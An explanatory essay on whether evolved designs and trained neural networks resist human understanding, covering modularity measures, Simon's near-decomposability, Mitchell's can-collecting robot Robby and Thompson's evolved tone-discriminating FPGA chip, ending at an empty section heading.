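# Do evolved designs and trained neural networks resist human understanding? Modularity and the limits of interpretability

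## What modularity is, how it is measured and why understanding is thought to need it

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that work largely on their own. Engineers design cars to be highly modular, so a mechanic can replace the battery without touching the brakes, and can explain how the brakes work without mentioning the battery. Natural selection shaped the parts of a liver cell, and an automatic training procedure shapes the internal parts of a neural network, the kind of computer program behind today's AI systems. Nobody planned the parts in either case. Biologists and AI researchers therefore both ask whether such systems divide into parts that people can study one at a time and, if not, whether people can understand them at all.

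One pessimistic answer consists of three claims:

1. Blind optimisation, meaning any process that keeps whatever works better without following a plan, yields designs that lack modules.
2. People understand complex systems only by dividing them into modules.
3. Evolved organisms and trained networks are therefore largely beyond human understanding.

Each claim can fail separately. Blind optimisation sometimes produces modular designs and sometimes doesn't. *Evolution of Modularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts real organisms, whose protein subunits often keep working when biologists fuse them to other proteins, with the products of simulated evolution, which it calls "a mess". The claim that people need modularity fails if they can understand a system in some other way. Even if both premises hold in general, the conclusion can fail, because modularity comes in degrees and a system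 with few clean parts may still have enough of them. The conclusion could also be true for a different reason, since ten thousand tidy modules might be too many for anyone to follow. *Evolution and modularity* (Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen, 2013) claims only that selection *can* produce designs beyond unaided human understanding.

### Search without a plan

A genetic algorithm is a computer search modelled on natural selection. The programmer represents each candidate design as a string of numbers, roughly as DNA encodes an organism, and starts with a population of random strings. The computer runs every candidate on the task and gives it a score, called its fitness. It pairs the high scorers as parents, cuts both strings at a random point, joins the front of one to the back of the other, then changes a few numbers at random. The offspring replace the old population and the cycle repeats, often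 for hundreds of generations.

A neural network is made of artificial neurons, each of which does a small calculation. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each later layer works on the numbers from the layer before, and the last one gives the answer. What the network does depends on its weights, and a large language model has billions of them.

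Gradient descent sets those weights. For example, a neuron that multiplies its input by a single weight might need to turn an input of 2 into an output of 6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to the weight, here −16, so raising the weight slightly will lower the error. Raising it by a small fraction of the slope's size, here 0.05 times 16, moves the weight to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the squared error to 5.76. Training repeats this over many examples and adjusts all the weights together, each according to its own slope.

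An engineer with the same task would normally divide it before building anything. One routine would read the digits and another would add them, and the engineer would decide in advance what passes between the two. Genetic algorithms and gradient descent both lack this step. Fitness and error both measure the performance of the whole, so a change that makes one piece serve three purposes counts as an improvement whenever the whole performs better. A genetic algorithm finds changes by trying random ones and discarding most of them, while gradient descent calculates a useful direction for every weight at once. Neither procedure rules out modules, so whether they appear has to be tested by experiment.

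### Near-decomposability

The idea that understanding depends on parts goes back at least to the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon. His paper *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The temperature at first varies widely from cubicle to cubicle, but after a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature.

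Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their average temperatures, not on the temperatures of individual cubicles within them. Mathematically, the system can be described by a table of heat flows between every pair of cubicles. If each room's cubicles are listed together, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some chosen limit. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, an observer can follow the entire building with one thermometer per room.

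Very few conceivable systems have this property, but Simon thought it common in nature, partly because complex systems evolve faster from stable subassemblies. Systems without it, he wrote, may to a considerable extent "escape our observation and our understanding", because following them would take more memory and computation than people have. Later writers, including Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen, read this as a strict requirement on anything a finite mind could understand. Simon's own claim is weaker, and it rests on limits of memory and computation, which computers have extended enormously since 1962. He also left open how far the world looks hierarchical only because people overlook whatever isn't.

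### Wiring and work

Simon's rooms are modules in two senses, structural and functional, and a system can be modular in one sense but not the other. A system is structurally modular if its parts form densely connected groups with few connections between them. It is functionally modular if something can disrupt one of its functions without disrupting the others.

An imaginary office has six clerks who handle invoices and complaints. They sit in two rooms of three and talk almost only to their roommates, but each clerk takes whatever letter arrives next. This office has structural modularity without functional modularity, because the conversations fall into two groups but closing either room slows both invoices and complaints. Suppose instead that all six share one room and all talk to each other, but three handle only invoices and the other three only complaints. Complaints would still be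 answered on time if the invoice clerks fell ill, so this office has functional modularity without structural modularity.

The usual measure of structural modularity is a score called Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. It takes a network and a proposed division into groups, and adds up one term for each group:

Q = sum over groups of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

L is the number of connections in the whole network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the sum of the members' connection counts. The first part of the term is the share of all connections that lie inside the group. The second part, which is subtracted, is roughly the share that would lie there by chance. Each connection has two ends, so the network has 2L ends, and d of them belong to the group. If the ends were joined at random, the chance that both ends of a connection landed in the group would be about (d/2L)². McDiarmid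 and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, call the subtracted part the "degree tax".

In the two-room office, let each clerk be a dot and each regular conversation a line. The three clerks in each room all talk to one another, forming a triangle, and one friendship across the corridor joins the two triangles, so L = 7. Each triangle has l = 3. Two of its clerks have two connections each and the third, who has the friend across the corridor, has three, so d = 7. Each group contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, so Q is about 0.36. Other divisions score lower. Moving one of the two friends into the other room's group gives 0.12, and treating all six clerks as a single group gives exactly 0. Unless otherwise stated, a network's score is the score of its best division.

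Whether 0.36 is high depends on the number of groups, because Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/k for k groups. For two groups the limit is 0.5. In the one-room office, where all 15 possible conversations take place, dividing the staff into invoice clerks and complaint clerks scores −0.1, even though that division matches their work exactly.

### Why a raw score misleads

Searching all possible divisions of a network for the best one will find groups in almost any sparse network. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed this in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* for random networks, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being connected. If there are 200 nodes and the chance is 2 per cent, the search typically finds seven groups with about 36 connections inside each, compared with about eight in a random division. Their formula gives this undesigned network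 a score of roughly 0.49, well above the two-room office's score.

Researchers therefore compare a network with scrambled versions of itself, in which every node keeps its number of connections but the partners change. *Modular co-evolution of metabolic networks* reports that the network of chemical reactions in human metabolism has a modularity score of 0.887, close to the maximum of 1, but that fifty scrambled versions averaged 0.780. The difference is real, at 19 standard deviations, but *Community detection in graphs* (2009) warns against converting this kind of figure into a probability, because the scores of random networks do not follow a bell curve.

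Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, used a normalised score that builds the comparison in:

(Q of the real network − average Q of the scrambled ones) / (highest possible Q − average Q of the scrambled ones)

A result of 0 means the network is no more modular than chance, and 1 means it is as modular as possible. If the maximum modularity for the human network is close to 1, its 0.887 becomes about 0.5 on this scale.

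Modularity scores can also be compared with baselines other than scrambled networks. In the simulations of *Evolution of Networks for Body Plan Patterning*, random gene networks scored about 0.29 and modular networks that the researchers designed by hand scored about 0.65. Networks that had mutated for generations with no task to perform reached 0.45. Mutation alone had raised their score, so a score of 0.45 in a real organism would not by itself show that selection had produced it.

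There is also reason to doubt the groups themselves. Q has what McDiarmid and Skerman call a resolution limit: in a large enough network, the best division lumps small groups together. If we add separate pieces to the network of two joined triangles until it has 25 connections in total, the highest-scoring division puts all six clerks in one group, even though the connections among them haven't changed. Small errors in the data change the score only slightly (deleting one connection in a hundred moves it by less than 0.02), but they may completely change the groups' membership, which is a problem for anyone who wants to study the groups and not just count them.

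### What the wiring leaves open

Even a well-normalised Q describes only connections, so the two-room office scores 0.36 whether or not its rooms specialise. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how much this matters. They trained networks of two groups of 100 neurons, each fully connected internally. Each group received its own picture of a handwritten digit, and the network had to return one of the two digits, depending on whether both were odd or both even. Each group could specialise in its own digit and send the other group only whether that digit was odd or even. They then varied the number of connections between the groups from one in each direction to all 10,000.

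At Q = 0.35, out of a possible 0.5, the groups showed little or no specialisation. On two of three measures, specialisation began to rise only above 0.49, with fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections in place. Béna and Goodman (2025) saw the same pattern with groups of 25 neurons in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, where specialisation was still weak above 0.4. They also found that it grew when neurons and connections were scarce, and disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated. These are toy networks, and the result doesn't mean that structural modules seldom match functional ones. Parter and colleagues found that most structural modules in the metabolism of the gut bacterium *E. coli* correspond to one recognisable function. In *Buchnera*, a relative that lives inside aphids, many modules mix several functions,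 so the match has to be checked case by case.

Fly embryos show the opposite mismatch, with non-modular wiring producing modular behaviour. Four gap genes help to lay out the body from head to tail, and they regulate one another so densely that no clusters stand out. Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, removed each gene in turn from a detailed computer model and looked at which stretches of the embryo changed. In each of three stretches, one gene was dispensable, which left three overlapping trios of genes. The trios have the same pattern of interactions but behave differently. Towards the front they hold boundaries still, and further back they make boundaries drift forward. One trio is close to a tipping point, so a mutation can change its behaviour while leaving the others nearly unchanged.

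Some circuits do not divide even in this looser sense. In *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits*, Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues (2017) searched all 1,200 possible wirings of two genes for circuits that could produce two different patterns in a tissue, with both genes needed for each pattern. Some of these circuits were two simpler ones laid on top of each other. Others, which they named emergent, could not be separated this way but were just as robust in the simulations.

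### Testing function by breaking things

To find out what a part does, researchers switch it off and see what stops working, a method called ablation. In an artificial network, this can be as simple as setting a neuron's output to zero. In brains, researchers depend on injuries, surgery or drugs, whose effects rarely match the boundaries of the part being studied.

The result of a single ablation is ambiguous. If damage to part A ruins arithmetic but spares reading, part A may be specialized for arithmetic, or arithmetic may simply be harder and suffer first from any damage. A double dissociation rules out the second explanation. If removing part A harms arithmetic but not reading, and removing part B harms reading but not arithmetic, then neither task is more fragile in general, and the two must rely at least partly on different things.

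Even so, Béna and Goodman caution that experiments that damage one place at a time, including double dissociations, can mislead. Such experiments can miss what a part does if another part can take over. If two clerks can each handle all the invoices alone, sending either one home changes nothing, and an investigator who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither handles invoices. Knowing which parts matter is also not enough to know how they work together. In *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology*, Jaeger and Monk (2021) argue that knocking out genes is a good way to list the necessary components but, except in the simplest cases, doesn't explain how those components produce the behaviour.

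Such tests belong to a larger procedure that the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), call decomposition and localisation. Researchers pick one thing the system does and divide it conceptually into simpler operations that together would be enough to produce it. Working memory, for instance, might consist of a store that rehearses sounds and another that binds events together. Separately, they divide the physical system into components. Then they try to match operations to components, with ablation as one of the main tools. If the match fails, they revise either division or reconsider whether they described the phenomenon properly.

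Jaeger and Monk object that this approach assumes a part behaves the same in isolation as it does within the system. Engineered systems have this property because engineers design them that way. However, *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, defends decomposition and argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to demand of a pathway. So people may learn about a system by taking it apart even if it fails Simon's test.

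### Understanding as answering what-if questions

A common argument that understanding needs parts starts from the philosopher James Woodward's (1997) account of explanation. In this account, explaining something means tracing what depends on what, in a way that would in principle support interventions. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Air pressure is a better explanation because the weather would have been different if the pressure had been. On this view, a person understands a system to the extent that they can say correctly what would happen if some piece of it changed. A feeling of insight doesn't count as understanding, and neither does a compact description that can't be used to answer such questions.

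Such questions seem to require pieces that can change one at a time. "What if this valve were stuck?" has a usable answer only if a stuck valve leaves the other working relationships in the engine as they were, or alters them in ways the mechanic's model includes. If every local change also alters relationships elsewhere in ways the model omits, the model gives wrong answers after any change. Suppose a system has twenty on/off switches. If their effects are separate, learning them takes 21 experiments, one for the starting point and one for each switch. If the effect of each switch depends on the settings of all the others, there are 2²⁰ combinations to try, a little over a million. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Understanding non-modular functionality*, concluded that modularity is a necessary condition for understanding.

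The modularity that this reasoning supports requires only that the system have some description in which changes stay local or spread in a way people can track. The wiring need not form clusters, and the pieces need not be single genes or single neurons. The fly's gap genes fail every test of structural modularity, but Verd and colleagues could still say which behaviour would shift under a mutation and which would hold. Q is therefore weak evidence of whether people can understand a system, or of whether they already have.

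Some philosophers reject the requirement more thoroughly. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localisation. If they are right, people can explain at least some systems without dividing them into parts. On Woodward's account, the value of such explanations depends on which what-if questions they let us answer. A model of the brain's overall activity, for example, might correctly predict the effect of a general anaesthetic without helping a surgeon decide where to cut.

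## Two evolved designs and why they are hard to explain

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen base their argument on a simulated robot called Robby, which collects empty soda cans. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell devised Robby to teach people about genetic algorithms, and the two philosophers repeated her simulation. A second example is a real chip that the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved to distinguish two musical tones, which it did in a way even he could not fully explain.

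### A robot that leaves cans behind

Robby moves around a 10-by-10 grid in which about half the squares hold a can. It sees only its own square and the four adjoining ones, and it has no memory. On each of the 200 turns in a run, it can step north, south, east or west, step in a random direction, stay put, or try to pick up a can. Under the scoring rules in *Exploring Complexity In Science and Technology* (Fletcher 2010), Robby earns 10 points for picking up a can, loses 1 for trying to pick one up from an empty square, and loses 5 for walking into a wall. A perfect score is therefore about 500.

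Each of the five visible squares is either empty, a can or a wall, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A strategy is a table that assigns one of seven actions to each combination, and the genetic algorithm breeds these tables. Mitchell points out in a lecture for the teaching site Complexity Explorer that there are 7²⁴³ possible tables, far too many to try one by one. Many entries never matter because their combinations, such as five walls, cannot occur. Only 128 combinations are possible on an open grid.

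Mitchell's own strategy picks up a can if there is one in the current square, otherwise moves to an adjacent square that has one, and otherwise moves at random. It averages 346 points, and her best evolved strategy averages 486. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen found a smaller gap, about 480 points against 420 for a strategy written by a programmer, and the evolved strategies needed some 800 generations to overtake it. The size of the advantage depends on how good the human-written strategy is.

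In another Complexity Explorer lecture, Mitchell shows that the best strategy in the first random population averaged −81, mostly because it kept walking into the same wall. By generation 10, the best strategy was to do nothing, which scored 0.

The late strategies win partly through a trick that looks like a mistake. Suppose three cans lie in a row from west to east, with open floor around them, and Robby is on the middle one. Mitchell's strategy picks up the middle can and then, say, the western one. The eastern can is now two squares away, out of sight, and Robby has no memory of it. An evolved Robby leaves the middle can as a marker, steps west and picks up the western can. Robby can still see the middle can, so it goes back for it, and from there it can see the eastern one.

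Four table entries are enough to produce the trick in this layout:

| Robby's square | Adjoining cans | Action |
|---|---|---|
| can | west and east | move west |
| can | east only | pick up |
| empty | east only | move east |
| can | none | pick up |

With these entries Robby collects all three cans in six turns. If the second entry is "move east" instead of "pick up", Robby steps west, finds a can with another to its east, and steps back. It is then on the middle can again with cans on both sides, so it steps west, and it keeps moving between the two squares until time runs out. The first entry hasn't changed, but it has gone from clever to useless, so a reader can't tell which it is from that entry alone.

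In the replication, the best robot of generation 1,500 combined the marker trick with a second strategy. Once much of the grid was empty, it followed the walls around the board. When it detected a can, it turned towards the centre, cleared the area, using markers where it could, and returned to the south wall. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen compare this to a vacuum cleaner.

Adding a few extra walls at random places made the robot's average score collapse. Judging from the table, there are two likely reasons. On the original grid, a wall to the south always meant the southern edge of the board, so an entry that kept Robby moving along that edge would now also apply beside any obstacle. The extra walls also create combinations that never came up during evolution, such as walls to both north and south, so selection had no chance to improve those entries. The collapse shows that the strategy was brittle,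 but not that it was hard to understand, since anyone who had noticed the wall-following could have guessed that new walls would cause trouble.

### From the robot to the limits of understanding

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen begin their argument with the table's lack of dedicated parts. The marker trick and wall-following don't have separate blocks of entries. Every entry is available to both, and there is no level of organisation between single moves and the behaviour of the whole robot. They call this a flat hierarchy.

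The two strategies therefore interact strongly. Changing an entry that helps with markers also changes how Robby follows walls, so an observer cannot work out the effect of changing one strategy while holding the other fixed. Finally, an entry's contribution depends on the rest of the table and the layout of the board. Without clusters of cans, for example, nobody would notice the marker trick.

If understanding means being able to answer what-if questions, people don't understand Robby's evolved strategy well. They can say what a single entry makes Robby do, but not how changing it would affect the score. To work that out, they would need intermediate operations whose effects stay separate, which the evolved strategy lacks. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen conclude that selection can create designs that unaided humans cannot understand, even in principle.

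"Beyond understanding" seems too strong for Robby. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen identified both strategies by watching the robot, and Mitchell found the marker trick by comparing her strategy with the evolved one in many layouts. Knowing the trick lets a person answer some what-if questions correctly, such as what would happen if someone removed the marker can while Robby was one square to the west. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen argue, however, that knowing these two strategies doesn't amount to understanding the whole. The marker trick takes slightly different forms in different situations, and they see it as a collection of separately evolved habits whose value depends on how well they fit the rest of Robby's movements. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could predict scores from the table by eye, but it doesn't make the robot's behaviour as a whole impossible to understand.

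Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen also concede two differences between Robby and a living thing. Each of Robby's genes is a move, whereas an organism's genes guide the growth of a body, and some biologists have suggested that development itself favours modular designs. They answer that their argument concerns selection in general, and that development might also produce non-modular functions, particularly if something like selection among groups of neurons shapes the brain.

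The other difference is that Robby's task never changed. A fixed task favors strategies that exploit every regularity of one environment, whereas goals that keep changing in a modular way can produce modular solutions. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen think human cognition probably evolved under such changing demands. They leave open how modular it became, and add that even a modular mind may not divide into the parts that introspection or a programmer would suggest.

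Their solution is for a person and a computer to understand a system together, which is possible if understanding is judged only by correct answers. This would be easy for Robby. Each of the 128 entries that matter has six alternative actions, so there are 768 ways to change one entry, and a computer could score them all. Changing two entries at once gives 292,608 variants, still a manageable number. Researchers who get one AI system to explain the insides of another rely on a similar division of labour.

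This solution may count too many programs as understood, however. A computer that can run Robby can already answer any what-if question about it by making the change and rerunning the simulation. If that counts as understanding, then every program that people can run and edit is understood from the start, including the largest neural network. Otherwise, the person has to do more than look up answers, such as choosing which questions to ask or predicting cases that the computer hasn't run. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen do not say what separates understanding a program from looking up answers about it.

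### A chip that distinguishes two tones without a clock

Robby's world contains only what the programmer put there. In Thompson's mid-1990s experiment at the University of Sussex, the genetic algorithm worked on a physical chip, so selection could act on anything the chip did. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, which a computer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. It had a 64 by 64 grid of small units called cells, and Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass the result on. A string of 1,800 bits specified the circuit.

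The circuit in Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The tones were 1 kHz and 10 kHz square waves, which jump back and forth between high and low. A circuit with a clock, a component that ticks at a steady rate, could easily tell them apart by counting the ticks in each wave, but Thompson supplied no clock or other outside components. The cells react within about 5 nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to measure intervals at least 20,000 times longer than the reaction time of its parts, which many people thought was impossible.

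Thompson started with 50 random bit strings. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed. The new score rewarded very small improvements. At five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

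The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 220, the best one was roughly copying its input to its output. At generation 1,400, Thompson saw an output that was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms. The last stray spikes had disappeared by about generation 4,100. *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular account from Damn Interesting, gives the chip a success rate of more than 50 per cent at generation 1,400, but Thompson scored the circuits by a voltage difference, not a success rate.

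To find which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random and clamped them, fixing their outputs at 0 or 1. It released a clamp only if performance dropped. For some cells the drop was too small for the program to detect, so Thompson watched an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch rare spikes.

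The working circuit needed only 32 cells. Some retellings give a different number, such as the 37 logic gates in a forum comment by rkagerer. The circuit was full of feedback loops and had no visible modules. The lack of modules didn't surprise Thompson, because his way of encoding circuits didn't favour them.

The oddest result was that clamping some cells with no connected path to the output still made the circuit worse. The effect was small for most of these cells, but clamping one of them badly damaged performance. Two active connections passed through that cell, although its own output was not used. Thompson suggested that the isolated cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Retellings such as rkagerer's present electromagnetic coupling as a finding rather than a guess.

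Temperature also mattered, but the circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range it had encountered during evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, wrongly reports that it worked only at the specific temperature conditions of the lab. Thompson also tested the chip at 43 °C, by heating it with a light bulb, and at 23.5 °C, by opening the laboratory windows on a chilly evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. At 43 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment, and at 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone briefly rose to 5 volts.

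The circuit's performance also depended on its position on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

### What Thompson and Layzell explained

Thompson and Paul Layzell later tried to work out how the circuit kept time. They began by treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate, a simplification they knew to be partly wrong. This let them draw the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, labelled A, B and C. According to the diagram, whenever the input went high, the feedback loops in A and B broke and both parts settled into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which supplied the output, was a loop that could hold a steady value.

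They then discovered that the circuit didn't need a continuous tone. It responded correctly to a single high pulse (500 microseconds long at 1 kHz, 50 microseconds at 10 kHz), and its output settled within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. This was very hard to reconcile with the diagram, because the output depended on the pulse's length even though nothing seemed to happen in the circuit during the pulse.

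They checked whether the circuit was really inactive during the pulse. Its power consumption fell to the resting level. They routed signals from every feedback loop, one at a time, to an outside pin and saw no activity. They then built a detector from two spare cells to look for flickers too short to show up this way, and found none. They also simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips. Neither version could distinguish the tones, which suggested that the timing depended on some physical property of the original chip that was missing from the logic diagram.

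The evolutionary record helped more. Thompson and Layzell went back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. (Mitchell's robot has a similar history. The best strategy of generation 200 was already walking past cans, to no obvious benefit, and later generations confined the habit to situations where it paid.)

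Part A of the final circuit oscillated in a similar way, and these oscillations explain most of how the circuit works. The length of the pulse sets the state from which A starts oscillating when the pulse ends. Parts B and C use the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation to settle on a high or low output, which C then holds. Thompson and Layzell could simulate this second stage, which depended on precise delays in the wires from A to B and C. The mysterious isolated cells all lay on or beside those wires, and altering the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip.

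They never found out how the length of the pulse sets A's starting state. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, heat from the chip itself and several other explanations. Their best guess was that a small unintended capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

This result counts against citing the chip as proof that evolved designs have no parts. Thompson and Layzell divided it into parts with different jobs, although the parts interact closely just after each pulse and the division came from a diagram that was only sometimes valid. The obstacle to a full explanation was a physical effect inside one of the parts, which tidier wiring would not have revealed. Even without explaining that effect, they could conclude that the circuit is very unlikely to start misbehaving in a new way after months of use, because every high half of the input wave resets it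 to the same logic state.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts another case of selection exploiting physics, from an experiment by Layzell and Jon Bird. They tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitors it would normally need. One circuit scored almost perfectly although it looked as if it shouldn't work. It had become a radio receiver and was picking up a signal from its surroundings. The design was as alien as Thompson's, but it was easy to explain once the researchers looked beyond the circuit board.

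### Attempts to repeat the experiment

For years, hardly anyone could repeat Thompson's experiment directly. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) explain in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* that the manufacturer discontinued the chip and that later FPGAs had secret, often encrypted, configuration formats. Researchers can't sensibly use a genetic algorithm to evolve bit strings without knowing what the bits do. The work became possible again after hobbyists and researchers decoded the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip.

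Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve an oscillator with a chosen frequency, another of Thompson's early tasks. When they loaded the evolved design onto three more chips of the same model, it produced no measurable output on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. A simple oscillator they had designed by hand varied by only about 6 per cent from chip to chip. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the evolved oscillator's frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and it recovered when the chip cooled. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) had already reported that evolved oscillators were sensitive to temperature and to the individual piece of silicon, so this dependence was not unique to Thompson's chip.

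A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) described a successful replication of the tone discriminator on an iCE40, with a set-up that could load more than 130 times as many circuits per second as earlier attempts. *Evolution in Materio* reports a looser version of the experiment that used a different physical medium to separate tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz, though not every attempt worked. These results make it hard to dismiss Thompson's success as a fluke, but they can't show what kept time in the original circuit, because a new chip has different physics and evolution may have found a different solution on it.

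### How much two small cases can prove

Robby and the chip show that selection *can* produce designs whose working parts are hard to identify and whose behaviour depends on details that an engineer would try to exclude. One clear example is enough to show this is possible, but two cases that people retell because they are strange are a poor sample for judging what selection usually produces. A genetic algorithm that produced a neat, conventional circuit would be unlikely to appear in a collection of surprising anecdotes, so such collections are almost no evidence of how often evolved designs are opaque.

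It is discouraging that two specialists could not entirely explain a circuit of only 32 cells, even with its complete wiring, its complete evolutionary history and full control of its input. A living cell has far more components, and biologists have no such record of its ancestors. But a larger system need not be tangled in the same way, and Thompson's circuit was unusual because it could use every analogue quirk of its chip. A neural network in software has no counterpart to the unknown capacitance, since researchers can read every number that affects its output. If such a network is hard to understand, it must be because of how the numbers combine, so Robby is the closer comparison.

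Both experiments also put little selection pressure on the designs to be modular. The task stayed the same throughout, and Thompson's score did not penalize extra connections.

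## When selection produces modules and when it does not

Simon expected evolved systems to be modular because modular systems are quicker to put together. He illustrated the point with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. The telephone rings often, and whenever one of them answers it, the unfinished piece in his hands falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses every part he has assembled so far. Hora builds groups of ten parts that hold together on their own, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only the group he is working on.

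Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call for every part added. Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts without a call in about 4 of every 100,000 attempts. Hora completes a group in about 90 per cent of his attempts, though he has to complete 111 groups per watch. Simon concluded that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long, but his calculation contains a mistake. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, explains that Simon counted the work lost per interruption when he needed the work lost per finished assembly. Adding a part takes T = 1/0.99 attempts on average, and every attempt at part k requires the k − 1 parts before it to be in place. The average number of steps needed to assemble k parts is therefore

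S(k) = T + T × S(k − 1)

This gives 2,316,257 steps per watch for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, so the true ratio is about 1,973.

Hora's advantage comes entirely from the interruptions. If the telephone never rang, Tempus would need 1,000 steps and Hora 1,110, because Hora also has to join his groups together. With one call for every 5,000 parts, Tempus would still be slightly faster.

Simon admitted that his assumptions were not very realistic, though he thought they understated the benefit of stable groups. His watchmaker story fits the first assembly of a complex thing from loose parts, such as a cell from molecules, but not the evolution of Robby or Thompson's chip. In a genetic algorithm, every candidate is a complete design from the start, and a bad mutation spoils one offspring without undoing the progress of the rest of the population. The story may explain why complex organisms contain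 pieces that once existed separately, but not why those pieces stay separate after selection has acted on the whole organism for millions of years.

### Why performance alone does not favour modules

Consider a system that takes in two numbers, x and y, passes them through two intermediate channels, and has to output the same two numbers. In the modular design, one channel carries x and the other carries y. In a mixed design, the first channel carries about 0.71 × (x − y) and the second carries about 0.71 × (x + y). The second stage recovers x by adding the two channels and y by subtracting the first from the second, multiplying each result by about 0.71. If x is 3 and y is 1, the channels carry about 1.41 and 2.83, and the outputs are 3 and 1.

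The two designs perform identically, but cutting a channel in the modular design destroys one output and spares the other, while cutting one in the mixed design damages both.

The same thing can happen in any system with two linear stages, meaning stages that only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. Let the matrix B hold the weights of the first stage and A those of the second. The system does its job if A·B = G, where G describes the required relation between inputs and outputs. Now take any invertible matrix R, which represents a way of mixing the channels that can be undone. Then

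(A·R)·(R⁻¹·B) = A·B = G

because R and its inverse cancel. Every modular solution therefore has infinitely many equivalents that work exactly as well, and nearly all of them mix the channels. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, note that modular solutions have measure zero among all the solutions. Roughly, someone who picked a solution at random would have no chance of picking a modular one.

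Selection can favour the modular design if it penalises weights, depending on the type of penalty. In the example above, G is the identity matrix and R is a rotation by 45 degrees. The modular design has four weights of 1 and four of 0, while the mixed design has eight weights of size 0.71.

| | Modular design | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | about 5.7 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |

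A penalty on absolute size is higher for the mixed design, but a penalty on squares is the same for both. This would hold for a rotation by any other angle, because rotation doesn't change sums of squares. Neural networks are commonly trained with a penalty on squared weights. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, use the same reasoning to argue that this penalty won't produce modules. Their own networks had nonlinear neurons, so the algebra above does not strictly apply to them, but the networks still mixed four unrelated tasks unless the neurons had noise that grew with their activity.

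Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, compared the two penalties directly by training networks on five related arithmetic tasks. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, they could find a small set of weights for each task that performed it almost as well as the full network and did worse on the others. With a penalty on the squares of the weights, the sets were much larger and less specialised, and they kept less of the full network's performance on their own task. The toy example predicts this difference, although the networks' early layers still did work that several tasks shared.

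### Goals that change one part at a time

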